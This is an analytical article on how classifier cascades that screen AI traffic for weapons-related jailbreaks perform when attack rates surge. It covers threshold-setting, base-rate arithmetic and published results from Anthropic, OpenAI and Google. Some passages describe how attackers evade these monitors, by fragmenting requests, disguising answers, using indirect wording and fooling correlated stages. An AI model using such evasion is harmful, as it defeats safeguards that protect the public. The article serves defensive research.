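# Safety cascades under sudden shifts in the base rate of adversarial traffic

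## How a safety cascade works and how its thresholds are set

A safety cascade is a chain of classifiers that screens requests to an AI model and the model's answers. A classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. The first stage uses little compute and screens all traffic, while a later stage uses more compute per item and processes only what the first passes on. AI companies use cascades mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and mainly in fields where the model's help could contribute to large-scale harm, such as biological and chemical weapons or attacks on computer systems.

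Each stage has a threshold, the score above which it escalates or blocks a request. Developers set these thresholds on ordinary traffic, in which attacks are rare. Attacks can quickly become much more common, for instance when a working jailbreak spreads or a product opens to a new group of users, but the thresholds do not adjust automatically. How well a cascade performs after such a shift depends on how it divides the work between its stages and on which traffic its developers used to set it up.

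### The path of one request

For example, a chemistry student might ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, why a reaction from a laboratory course runs out of control when the flask is too warm. While Claude writes its answer, the first stage computes a running score, and the talk of heat and runaway reactions pushes that score over the first threshold. This triggers a second check rather than a refusal. The system sends the question and the answer so far to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic has trained to recognize harmful exchanges, and combines the two stages' scores. The combined score stays under the second threshold, so the answer continues. If it had gone over, the system would have cut the answer off. Most requests never reach the second stage because their first score stays low.

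Anthropic says the main attraction of the design is that a false alarm in the first stage uses some computing but does not annoy the user, so the first stage can produce many of them.

Six quantities describe how such a system performs. The base rate, written π, is the share of all requests that are adversarial or harmful. Recall, R, is the share of harmful requests that the cascade catches. The false positive rate, written a below, is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The flag rate, F, is the share of traffic that the whole cascade blocks or reroutes, and it follows from the first three:

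F = πR + (1 − π)a

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, which is πR divided by F. The escalation rate is the share of traffic that the first stage sends to the second.

Suppose a million requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful, so that π is 0.01%. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.04%, the cascade catches 90 harmful requests and flags about 400 harmless ones. The flag rate is 0.049% and the precision is 18%. Precision is low despite the low false positive rate because harmful requests are rare, and it would rise with π even if the classifiers did not change.

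Lowering a threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. A cascade blocks a harmful request only if the first stage escalates it and the second flags it. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful requests and the second flags 90% of those (illustrative figures), the cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Improving the second stage can't raise recall above 95%, because the first stage doesn't escalate the other 5%.

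### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes the most fully documented cascade, which guards Anthropic's Claude models. It grew out of an earlier system that had separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic reported that this earlier system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and Claude's refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

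Further testing revealed two ways around it. Attackers could split a harmful request into fragments that each looked harmless and have the model reassemble them, or they could have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Such tricks usually make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They were not much reassured, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

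Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then scores the answer in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the model produces them, each time in the context of the prompt. A disguised answer is easier to recognize when the classifier can also see the prompt that contains its key. Red-teamers, people whom Anthropic paid to attack the system, found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of classifiers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight set questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned version of a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but running it on everything took about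 50% more computing than the system it replaced.

#### Two stages, two ways of choosing a threshold

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues placed a smaller exchange classifier, an internal model about a third of the size, in front of a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the two thresholds from opposite ends.

For the second stage, they set the threshold using WildChat, a public collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. They chose the threshold at which the second stage, working alone, would flag the highest-scoring 0.1% of those conversations. The calculation doesn't take attacks into account, so it fixes how often the classifier will interrupt ordinary users but doesn't aim for a particular recall.

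The first-stage threshold was set low enough for the classifier to flag "the vast majority" of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming datasets. This fixes recall on known attacks but not the escalation rate, which turned out to be about 10% of traffic.

The cost of such an arrangement follows from a simple formula, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had used in 2025 for a forerunner of the system:

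total cost = cost of stage one + f × cost of stage two

Here f is the fraction of harmless requests that go on to the second stage. If the second stage costs 1 unit per request, the first costs a third of a unit and f is 0.10, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report for the two-stage system of 2026. Most of the money therefore went to the weaker classifier, because it processed every request. A cheaper first stage was the obvious next step.

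#### The linear probe

That cheaper stage is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token it produces activations, the internal numbers from which it goes on to compute the next token. The probe takes those numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up with a constant and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·ψ + b)

The symbol ψ stands for the activations at the current token, w and b are the learned weights and constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds little computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

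Training the probe required care because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to classify an exchange partway through, when a harmful one may look the same as a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual method. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted the training loss toward the tokens with the highest scores. This weighting penalizes the probe very little for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but heavily for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

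They tested the result on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose material they had kept out of the training data. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe did better than the smaller of the two external classifiers and almost as well as the one from Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. Its scores correlated less closely with the external classifiers' scores than those did with each other. The two kinds of classifier thus tend to miss different attacks, and combining them worked better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which would become a problem if many scientists started using the model at once.

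#### The production system

The production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe as its first stage and a classifier from Haiku 4.5 as its second. When the probe's score exceeds the escalation threshold, the second stage scores the exchange as well, and the system computes a final score from both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores in this sum are logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, a probe that puts the chance of harm at 90% has a logit of 2.20, and a classifier that puts it at 20% has a logit of −1.39. After weighting, the final score is 1.21 − 0.62 = 0.59, which corresponds to a chance of about 64%. Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the final threshold.

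The probe's score therefore affects both the decision to escalate and the verdict, where it has slightly more than half the weight. An attack that lowers the score helps the attacker at both stages. In tests, equal weights were close to the best choice for the pair, which supports giving the probe about this much influence. However, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights on the same data they used to measure success.

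They do not explain how they chose the production probe's escalation threshold. This gap in the public record matters because the threshold determines how much traffic reaches the second stage and which attacks do not.

They do report results on live traffic. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, they ran the system in shadow deployment, recording its decisions on real requests without letting them take effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole cascade flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

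Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused, which makes it a flag rate. The difference is small in absolute terms, because the false positive rate can hardly be higher than the flag rate. However, the flag rate includes any attacks the system caught, so one cannot calculate the false positive rate or the precision without knowing how many there were.

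The table sets out how the four systems compare. Computing cost is relative to the last-generation pair of classifiers.

| System | Relative computing overhead | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Vulnerabilities found / queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate prompt and answer classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 / 695,000 |
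| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 / 569,000 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 / 198,000 |

The production system needs about a fortieth of the computing of the single exchange classifier and an eighth of that of the earlier cascade. The drop in refusals is smaller than it appears from the headline comparison with 0.38%, which was the rate for the original 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that system had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The production system's rate is about a third lower than that, but somewhat higher than the earlier cascade's.

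The vulnerability rates rest on very few discoveries. For one discovery in 198,000 queries, the 95% Poisson interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that contains all four figures in the table. The test conditions also changed, since the systems guarded different Claude models, and for the later two Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system, nobody found a universal jailbreak (one that works across most harmful tasks in a domain) that could answer all eight questions at half an unguarded model's level of detail. The bounty program found none against the earlier two-stage cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, with much effort and automated tools.

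### The same pattern at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar two-tier monitor for biological and chemical risks and for cybersecurity risks. The first tier is a set of fast topical classifiers, some of which use the model's activations. They determine only whether a conversation concerns one of the two risk areas. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the second tier, a language model trained to reason about safety policy. This model determines which category of OpenAI's threat taxonomy, if any, an answer falls into, and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, the system also pauses the text on the user's screen when activations suggest that harmful content is coming, until a separate check confirms this or rules it out.

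Anthropic's probe detects jailbreaks and should let most biology questions through, while OpenAI's first tier detects topics and should escalate those questions, harmless or not. The escalation rate of OpenAI's first tier therefore depends on how often users ask about biology and cybersecurity, and a university course could raise it as easily as an attack. OpenAI's description of the monitor includes neither an escalation rate nor the thresholds. The company tests the whole system on a set of difficult examples consisting of borderline cases from production traffic, conversations that its investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic conversations for behavior not yet observed in production. These examples are good for measuring recall on hard cases, but they can't be used to measure the flag rate or precision on live traffic, because OpenAI chose the mix of harmful and harmless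 material.

Google DeepMind has put activation probes into the public versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), the research behind these probes, includes a cascade with two thresholds, both on the probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and only those in between go to a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decides. With about 8% of cases going to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. The 8% comes from test datasets, not Gemini's traffic, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 5.5%.

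Kramár and colleagues are more explicit than the other developers about how to weigh one error against another. To set the threshold for a probe working alone, they minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data (examples held back from training). False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on "hard negatives", legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, 2. The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so only the first two weights affected the threshold. Under that ten-to-one ratio, one more false alarm in every hundred ordinary prompts counted as much as ten more missed attacks in every hundred attacks. The researchers justify this weighting by the rarity of attacks (the paper has "true negatives", evidently a slip for "true positives") and by the wish almost never to flag an ordinary prompt.

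Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) survey production safeguards in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* and find the same design at all three companies, in which a check that takes little compute screens all traffic and a stronger one judges what it flags. They are designing a chip intended to make full screening of all traffic affordable, so they have an interest in presenting cascades as a compromise forced by cost. However, the developers' own accounts support them on this point.

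### What the settings assume about future traffic

Each threshold is set using a sample and works as intended only if future traffic resembles that sample. Even without a sudden shift in traffic, the resemblance is only approximate. Anthropic's last-generation pair of classifiers and its single exchange classifier both had thresholds that corresponded to refusing 0.1% of WildChat, a set of conversations with another company's chatbot. On production traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. The difference favored users, but the method did not guarantee that it would. WildChat may not contain the same proportion of chemists, programmers or pranksters as Claude's traffic.

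The Gemini tests show how large such gaps can become. One linear probe flagged 1.01% of short, harmless coding prompts, but 13.55% of very long prompts that Kramár and colleagues built by attaching whole code repositories to the same kind of harmless request. The probe they selected for further study missed 8.58% of plainly worded attacks and 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working alone, missed 8.58% and 20.65% respectively. A first-stage threshold that catches the vast majority of last year's red-team examples may not catch a jailbreak invented next month.

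Those are changes in what requests look like. The base rate can also change by itself, while harmful requests and harmless requests each keep looking as they did. Statisticians call this label shift. In that case the recall and the false positive rate of each classifier stay the same, but anything that depends on the mixture moves. The escalation rate is one example. If the first stage escalates a share r of harmful requests and a share h of harmless ones, then

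escalation rate = πr + (1 − π)h

When π is close to zero, the first term is negligible, and a developer can estimate the load on the second stage from harmless traffic alone. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their 2025 cost estimates, counting only harmless examples on the stated assumption that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of production traffic. The thresholds for the later two-stage system were also set without π. One was based on ordinary conversations and the other on a collection of attacks, with no estimate of how common attacks are relative to ordinary conversations. In the Gemini work, the rarity of attacks is part of the reason for the ten-to-one weighting, but it is treated as a constant.

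## What a higher attack share does when the thresholds stay fixed

*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) shows that label shift does not change how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) illustrates label shift with a diagnostic tool in a pandemic. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but many more patients have it.

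An attack wave fits this description if it brings more of the attacks that developers already know. A newly spread jailbreak may make matters worse by also lowering recall, but a higher attack share causes problems even if recall stays the same.

### A million requests at four base rates

With r and h again standing for the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the first stage escalates, R for the recall of the whole cascade and a for its false positive rate, three formulas describe N requests:

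escalation rate = h + π(r − h)

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)a)

missed attacks = Nπ(1 − R)

Suppose that r is 98%, h is 5.5%, R is 95% and a is 0.05%. The example is illustrative, but 5.5% and 0.05% match the escalation rate and flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live Claude traffic. Anthropic has not published the share of attacks in that traffic, but π can't exceed the flag rate divided by recall, because the flagged requests include every attack the cascade catches. If recall were 95%, the maximum would be 0.053%. The example starts below that, at 0.01%.

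| Base rate | Attacks per million requests | Attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged | Precision | Escalation rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 5 | 500 | 16% | 5.5% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 66% | 5.6% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 495 | 95% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 450 | 99.5% | 14.75% | 9.5% |

Misses grow in proportion to attacks, but the load on the second stage hardly changes at first because harmless requests make up nearly all of it. When π rises from 0.01% to 1%, misses increase a hundredfold, while the escalation rate increases by about a sixth. The escalation rate doesn't double until π reaches about 6%, when the cascade misses 600 times as many attacks as it did at 0.01%.

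Meanwhile, precision improves as the attack share rises. The odds that a flagged request is harmful equal π/(1 − π) multiplied by R/a, and R/a is 1,900 here. Staff who judged the cascade by the quality of its flags, or by complaints from wrongly blocked users, would have no reason to worry. The flag rate does react early, rising about 17-fold as the attack share goes from 0.01% to 1%, but a higher flag rate alone doesn't prove that attacks have become more common.

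As the base rate of attacks rises, the mix of requests reaching the second stage changes far more than their volume. Harmful requests make up 0.18% of escalated requests at a base rate of 0.01%, 15% at 1%, and 66% at 10%. At a base rate of 1%, the cascade misses 500 attacks, including 200 that the first stage never escalates.

The table holds total traffic constant, but attacks usually add to ordinary traffic. If harmless traffic stays at its original level and attacks grow to 10% of the total, the second stage receives almost three times as many requests as before, and queueing becomes a separate problem.

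### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The low precision in the table's first row has long been a known problem in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so a given record has a 2 in 100,000 chance of belonging to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The base-rate fallacy means judging an alarm by the detector's error rates alone and ignoring how rare the event is.

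Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection was limited by how well a detector could suppress false alarms rather than how well it could recognize intrusions. Several of the detectors he compared had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. He worried mainly about the person who has to respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He acknowledged that his attack frequencies were assumptions and that nobody had run such studies in computer security.

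In a cascade, the argument applies mainly to the final flags, especially if people review them, because a first-stage false alarm only triggers a second check.

Axelsson thought that intrusions would have to reach "say 30% or more" to change his calculations, and that the installation would have a serious problem by then anyway. But his formula gives a much lower figure. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, half of all alarms are real once the base rate π reaches 0.1%. That would mean about a hundred intrusions a day at his installation, which is hard to imagine, but a public AI service could reach that share when a jailbreak spreads.

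Later researchers mostly accept the arithmetic but disagree about what to do. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false alarm rates had improved at most about tenfold in two decades, while the volume of data had grown by more. He calculated that a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour on a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, enough to occupy about 37,000 analysts on each shift. Counting individual packets makes the total especially large, and he concedes that the problem is milder when a detector judges whole sessions. He recommends studying false alarms as closely as detections and finding ways to filter them out before or after the detector runs.

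*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models for finding malicious commands. The models produced many more false alarms than expected, and the paper attributes the excess to the base rate. It still advises against tuning the models to reduce false alarms, because they would then miss more attacks, and favors having analysts sort through the results. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* rejects both acting on every alarm and ignoring alarms altogether, and instead analyzes response policies based on waiting times.

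*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same calculation to AI monitoring. It tests whether language models can tell from the early steps of a task that it will end in an unethical act. At the paper's assumed base rate of 8%, only 44% of the flags from a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would be correct. No model achieved both a precision of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%, requirements the paper describes as lenient. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical cases. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but about two-thirds of its flags would be false at that base rate.

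The 8% is a stand-in taken from estimates of the share of queries to deployed chatbots that are malicious. It is about 150 times the 0.053% ceiling calculated above for Claude, most likely because the chatbot estimates cover many kinds of bad request, while Anthropic's cascade is meant to detect a narrow class of weapons-related ones. A base rate therefore means little without a definition of harm, and a developer with several cascades needs a separate π for each.

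### Reading safety benchmarks with the base rate in mind

Safety benchmarks usually report how often a model refuses harmful prompts. This resembles recall, and like recall it contains no information about how many such prompts arrive. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures. They propose weighting the failures by how common each kind of request is in real use:

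calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

This is the formula for missed attacks, divided by the number of requests. Yu and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalences from WildChat. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on the latter. But requests for sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat and self-harm requests only 0.05%. The calibrated frequencies are therefore about 9 in 1,000 and 1.1 in 100,000, a difference of roughly 800-fold. (Yu and colleagues print 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their own inputs.)

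If self-harm requests rose to 5% of traffic, the refusal rate would still be 97.8%, but the calibrated frequency would be a hundred times higher. The weighting is limited because benchmark prompts may be easier or harder to recognize than what users write, and because the formula leaves out how much damage each failure does.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide for a related reason. At a base rate of 0.01%, the cascade in the worked example is 99.95% accurate, while a system that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate. At 1%, the cascade is the more accurate of the two, at 99.90% compared with 99%. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a study of medical classifiers, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn that comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful. Erbacher would drop the measure from intrusion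 detection entirely, because it gives a correctly ignored harmless event the same weight as a detected attack.

### The threshold that minimizes cost

How far a threshold should move depends on what each error costs. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a request, meaning how many times more common its score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. Given the score, the odds that the request is harmful are L × π/(1 − π). Passing a harmful request costs C_miss, and flagging a harmless one costs C_false. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the odds of harm multiplied by C_miss exceed C_false, which gives

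L > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − π)/π

Suppose a missed attack does as much harm as 100 false alarms. At a base rate of 0.01%, the cascade should flag a request only if its score is at least about 100 times more typical of attacks than of harmless requests. At 1%, it should flag any request whose score is about as typical of attacks as of harmless requests, or more so. The correct threshold has fallen about a hundredfold, so one that was right before the base rate rose now lets through many requests that the cascade should flag. Keeping the old threshold means treating each missed attack as if it mattered a hundredth as much as before.

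Two illustrative settings of the same cascade show the size of the effect. The strict one has the 95% recall and 0.05% false positive rate of the worked example, and the looser one has 97% and 0.3%. At a base rate of 0.01%, the loss over a million requests is 1,000 units under the strict setting and 3,300 under the looser one, where a unit is the loss from one false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the loss is about 50,500 units under the strict setting and 33,000 under the looser one. The looser setting becomes the better choice once the base rate passes about 0.125%.

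One can also state the rule in terms of probability. As Flores and colleagues set out, if scores are accurate probabilities of harm, the best threshold depends only on the costs. With a ratio of 100 to 1 it is 1/101, or about 1%, at any base rate. But the scores themselves go stale when π changes. Tasche gives the standard correction, in which s is the old probability, π₀ the old base rate and π₁ the new one:

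new probability = (π₁/π₀)s / [(π₁/π₀)s + ((1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀))(1 − s)]

If a request has a 10% probability of harm when the base rate is 0.01%, the same request has a 92% probability when the base rate is 1%. Correcting the scores for the new base rate never changes their order, so it leads to the same decisions as moving the threshold. Doing neither can invalidate guarantees that held on the original data. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a change in the proportions of three classes a thousand times. Without a correction, their sets of predicted labels contained the true label less often than the specified rate, and reweighting the data for the new proportions fixed the shortfall.

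The rule also applies to the weights in Google DeepMind's Gemini work, where Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Each weight combines the cost of an error with how often prompts that could cause it arrive. If the attack share π was 0.01% (an assumption, since they give no figure), the ten-to-one weighting implies that one miss costs about as much as 1,000 false alarms. At an attack share of 1%, the same costs would call for giving the miss rate about ten times the weight of the false positive rate.

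In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) calculated the best settings for a detector modeled on one from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US defense research agency. They compared settings by expected cost and objected to Axelsson's use of a required false alarm rate to judge detectors. When a miss was counted as 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the best setting at the evaluation's base rate of 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions caught 72% of intrusions. At base rates just below one in a million, the best setting was stricter and caught 60%.

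Above a base rate of 0.71%, the policy with the lowest expected loss was to treat every session as an intrusion, whether or not the alarm sounded. The detector missed 28% of intrusions even at its most sensitive setting, so the absence of an alarm only reduced the odds of an intrusion to 28% of what they had been. At a base rate of 0.71%, that left odds of about 1 in 500, at which the expected loss from ignoring the session equaled the loss from a false alarm. Beyond some base rate, then, the detector is too weak to be useful, and the operator has to improve it or restrict access.

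Ulvila and Gaffney also combined two independent detectors with identical performance. It was best to respond only if both raised an alarm when intrusions were rarer than 2.5 in a million, and to respond if either did above that rate. A cascade that blocks only what both stages flag resembles the rule for rare intrusions. As the base rate rises, there is more reason to let either stage block on its own, but the second stage would then have to check all traffic, which would lose the savings that justify a cascade.

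### Should a threshold for catastrophic harm depend on the base rate?

A developer trying to prevent mass-casualty weapons might reject this calculation. If one miss could contribute to thousands of deaths, the ratio C_false/C_miss is close to zero, and the rule would flag almost anything at any plausible base rate. Users' tolerance for wrong refusals then limits how low the threshold can be set. Anthropic's fixed allowance of flags, 0.1% of WildChat conversations, fits this view.

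However, a developer who stops at an allowance of 0.1% has accepted that at some point further refusals are not worth the attacks they would prevent, and so does not treat a miss as infinitely bad. When attacks become a hundred times more common, each additional refusal prevents about a hundred times as many. The reasoning that justified 0.1% before the wave would therefore justify a higher allowance during it, unless users' tolerance is a hard limit.

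A variant of the objection is that if one successful attack does all the damage, the chance that at least one gets through matters more than the number that do. With 100 attacks per million requests and 95% recall, the expected number of misses is five, and the chance of at least one is above 99% if attacks succeed independently. A hundredfold increase in attacks can hardly raise that chance. But this is a reason to want much higher recall, and then the base rate matters again. If recall were 99.999%, the chance of at least one miss per million requests would rise from 0.1% to about 10% as π went from 0.01% to 1%.

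The best case for ignoring π is that attackers control it. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, derive the same dependence on (1 − π)/π as the cost-minimizing rule but point out that an intruder can choose how often to attack. They therefore treat the choice of setting as a game in which the intruder picks the base rate that costs the defender most. If the intruder can choose any rate at all, the defender's best setting is the one at which an average attack and an average harmless request cost the same:

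C_miss × (1 − R) = C_false × a

At this setting the intruder gains nothing by changing the rate, and the defender does not need to estimate π. But when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the cascade has to block a large share of harmless requests. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the false positive rate has to be 100 times the miss rate, so a cascade that missed only 0.5% of attacks would block half of all harmless requests.

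Cárdenas and colleagues also solve the game for an intruder who can move the base rate only within a range. They find that in most practical cases the worst rate is the top of that range, and that the defender should set the threshold for it. The threshold then stays fixed when π changes, but the developer has to decide in advance how high a base rate to prepare for, and more harmless requests are blocked even in quiet periods. In the illustrative comparison above, a developer who prepared for a base rate of 1% by keeping the looser setting permanently would wrongly block 3,000 harmless requests per million on an ordinary day instead of 500.

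## How attack waves and new users change the error rates

The label-shift calculations treat recall and the false positive rate as fixed, but both are averages over many kinds of request. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of harmful requests that belong to each kind, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the cascade's recall on each, then

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

The false positive rate is the same sort of average over kinds of harmless request.

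Real surges rarely fit the label shift assumption that the mix of requests within each class stays the same, because whatever causes a surge usually favors one kind of request. When a jailbreak spreads, most of the additional attacks use the same technique, and a campaign run from many accounts brings whatever requests its organizers need. Both mainly change recall, because they change the mix of attacks. A new group of users mainly changes the false positive rate, because it brings harmless requests that were rare when the developer set the thresholds.

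### A jailbreak that spreads

If a cascade catches 95% of the attacks its developers know about, it misses 500 of 10,000 additional attacks of the same kinds. If those 10,000 requests instead use a new technique that the cascade catches only 40% of the time, it misses 6,000, even though the base rate is the same. If the stream previously contained 100 known attacks, adding the 10,000 that use the new technique lowers overall recall from 95% to about 40.5%. Attacks increase about a hundredfold, while misses increase about 1,200-fold.

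Even the figure of 500 is less reliable than it looks, because requests that share a technique tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, one technique in twenty would always defeat the cascade and the other nineteen never would, so average recall would be 95%. If 10,000 attackers each choose a technique at random, close to 500 get through. If they all copy one randomly chosen technique, the expected number is still 500, but there is a 95% chance that none get through and a 5% chance that all 10,000 do.

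People also copy the techniques that have worked for somebody else, so the techniques that spread tend to be those on which recall is low. Recall measured on a collection of older attacks is therefore likely to overestimate recall during a wave.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much recall can depend on the attack technique. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and attacked them with automated searches. Against one family of attacks, a separate guard classifier cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. Against a second family, 19% of attacks got through, although that search had only a thirtieth of the budget. One linear probe was good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the attacks because they shifted its scores into the range typical of harmless prompts. These searches were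 designed to beat each defense, and most people who try a jailbreak do nothing so elaborate, but they can reuse a working technique once a determined attacker has published it.

Recall can also fall without any optimization. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests, each prepared in three versions with the same aim but wording that ranged from indirect to blunt. Each monitor was set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was the steadiest of the four text classifiers, flagging 76% of the blunt versions and 59% of the indirect ones. Gemma 4 31B, the model behind the monitors, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. A wave that made indirect wording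 popular would therefore lower the monitors' recall on the requests that the model is most willing to answer.

### When both stages miss the same requests

In the illustrative wave, suppose the first stage escalates half of the 10,000 attacks and the second flags 80% of those, which gives the 40% recall. The developer might respond by temporarily sending all traffic to the second stage. If the second stage also flags 80% of the 5,000 attacks that the first would have let through, misses fall from 6,000 to 2,000. But if the attack technique fools both stages on the same requests, the second stage flags none of those 5,000, and the developer runs many more checks while still missing 6,000 attacks.

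The benefit of a second check therefore depends on how far the two sets of misses overlap. For two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, either of which can block a request on its own, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is zero and the miss rates simply multiply.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this multiplication on 1,119 actions that AI agents might propose, such as deleting a database. The checks were a layer of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. Of the 560 actions that a check should have blocked, two of the judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. The pattern layer missed 13.4%, more than either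 judge, but pairing it with one of the judges worked better than pairing the two judges. Only 1.3% got past both the pattern layer and that judge, almost exactly what multiplication predicts.

The same experiment shows why testing each stage alone can mislead. Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern layer, which reduced that layer's misses by 20%. None of the newly caught actions had slipped past any panel of three judges, so the combined system did not improve. Independence also has limited value when a layer performs poorly on the traffic it receives. On a separate set of actions from areas the rules did not target, the pattern layer missed 52.9%, although no attacker was trying to evade it.

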